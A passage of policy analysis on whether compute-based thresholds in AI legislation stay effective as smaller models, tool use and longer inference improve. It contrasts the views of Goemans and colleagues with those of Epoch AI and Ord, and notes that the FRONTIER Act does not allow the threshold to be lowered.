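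The current laws may hold up better than the five cases suggest. Tools and longer inference can only draw on abilities that the underlying model supports. Most of the impressive agents that Goemans and colleagues describe, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Developers can also apply the same techniques to their largest models, so the most capable systems will probably still take a lot of compute to train. For this reason, Epoch AI and Ord both think compute thresholds remain useful.

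Goemans and colleagues accept much of this but answer that more people gain access to dangerous capabilities as smaller models improve, even if the best systems stay above the threshold. Both sides can be right, depending on the law's purpose. Covering the largest models should usually be enough to warn the public when a new danger first appears, but if the law is meant to control everyone who can cause that danger, it will miss more of them every year.

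Even if base models remain the main constraint, the thresholds can still become outdated, because developers keep learning to train equally capable base models with fewer operations. Some of those models will fall below 10^26 operations even without tools or longer inference. Epoch AI notes that if this were the only problem, policymakers could address it by updating the thresholds periodically. But they would have to lower the thresholds, which the FRONTIER Act would not let an official do.
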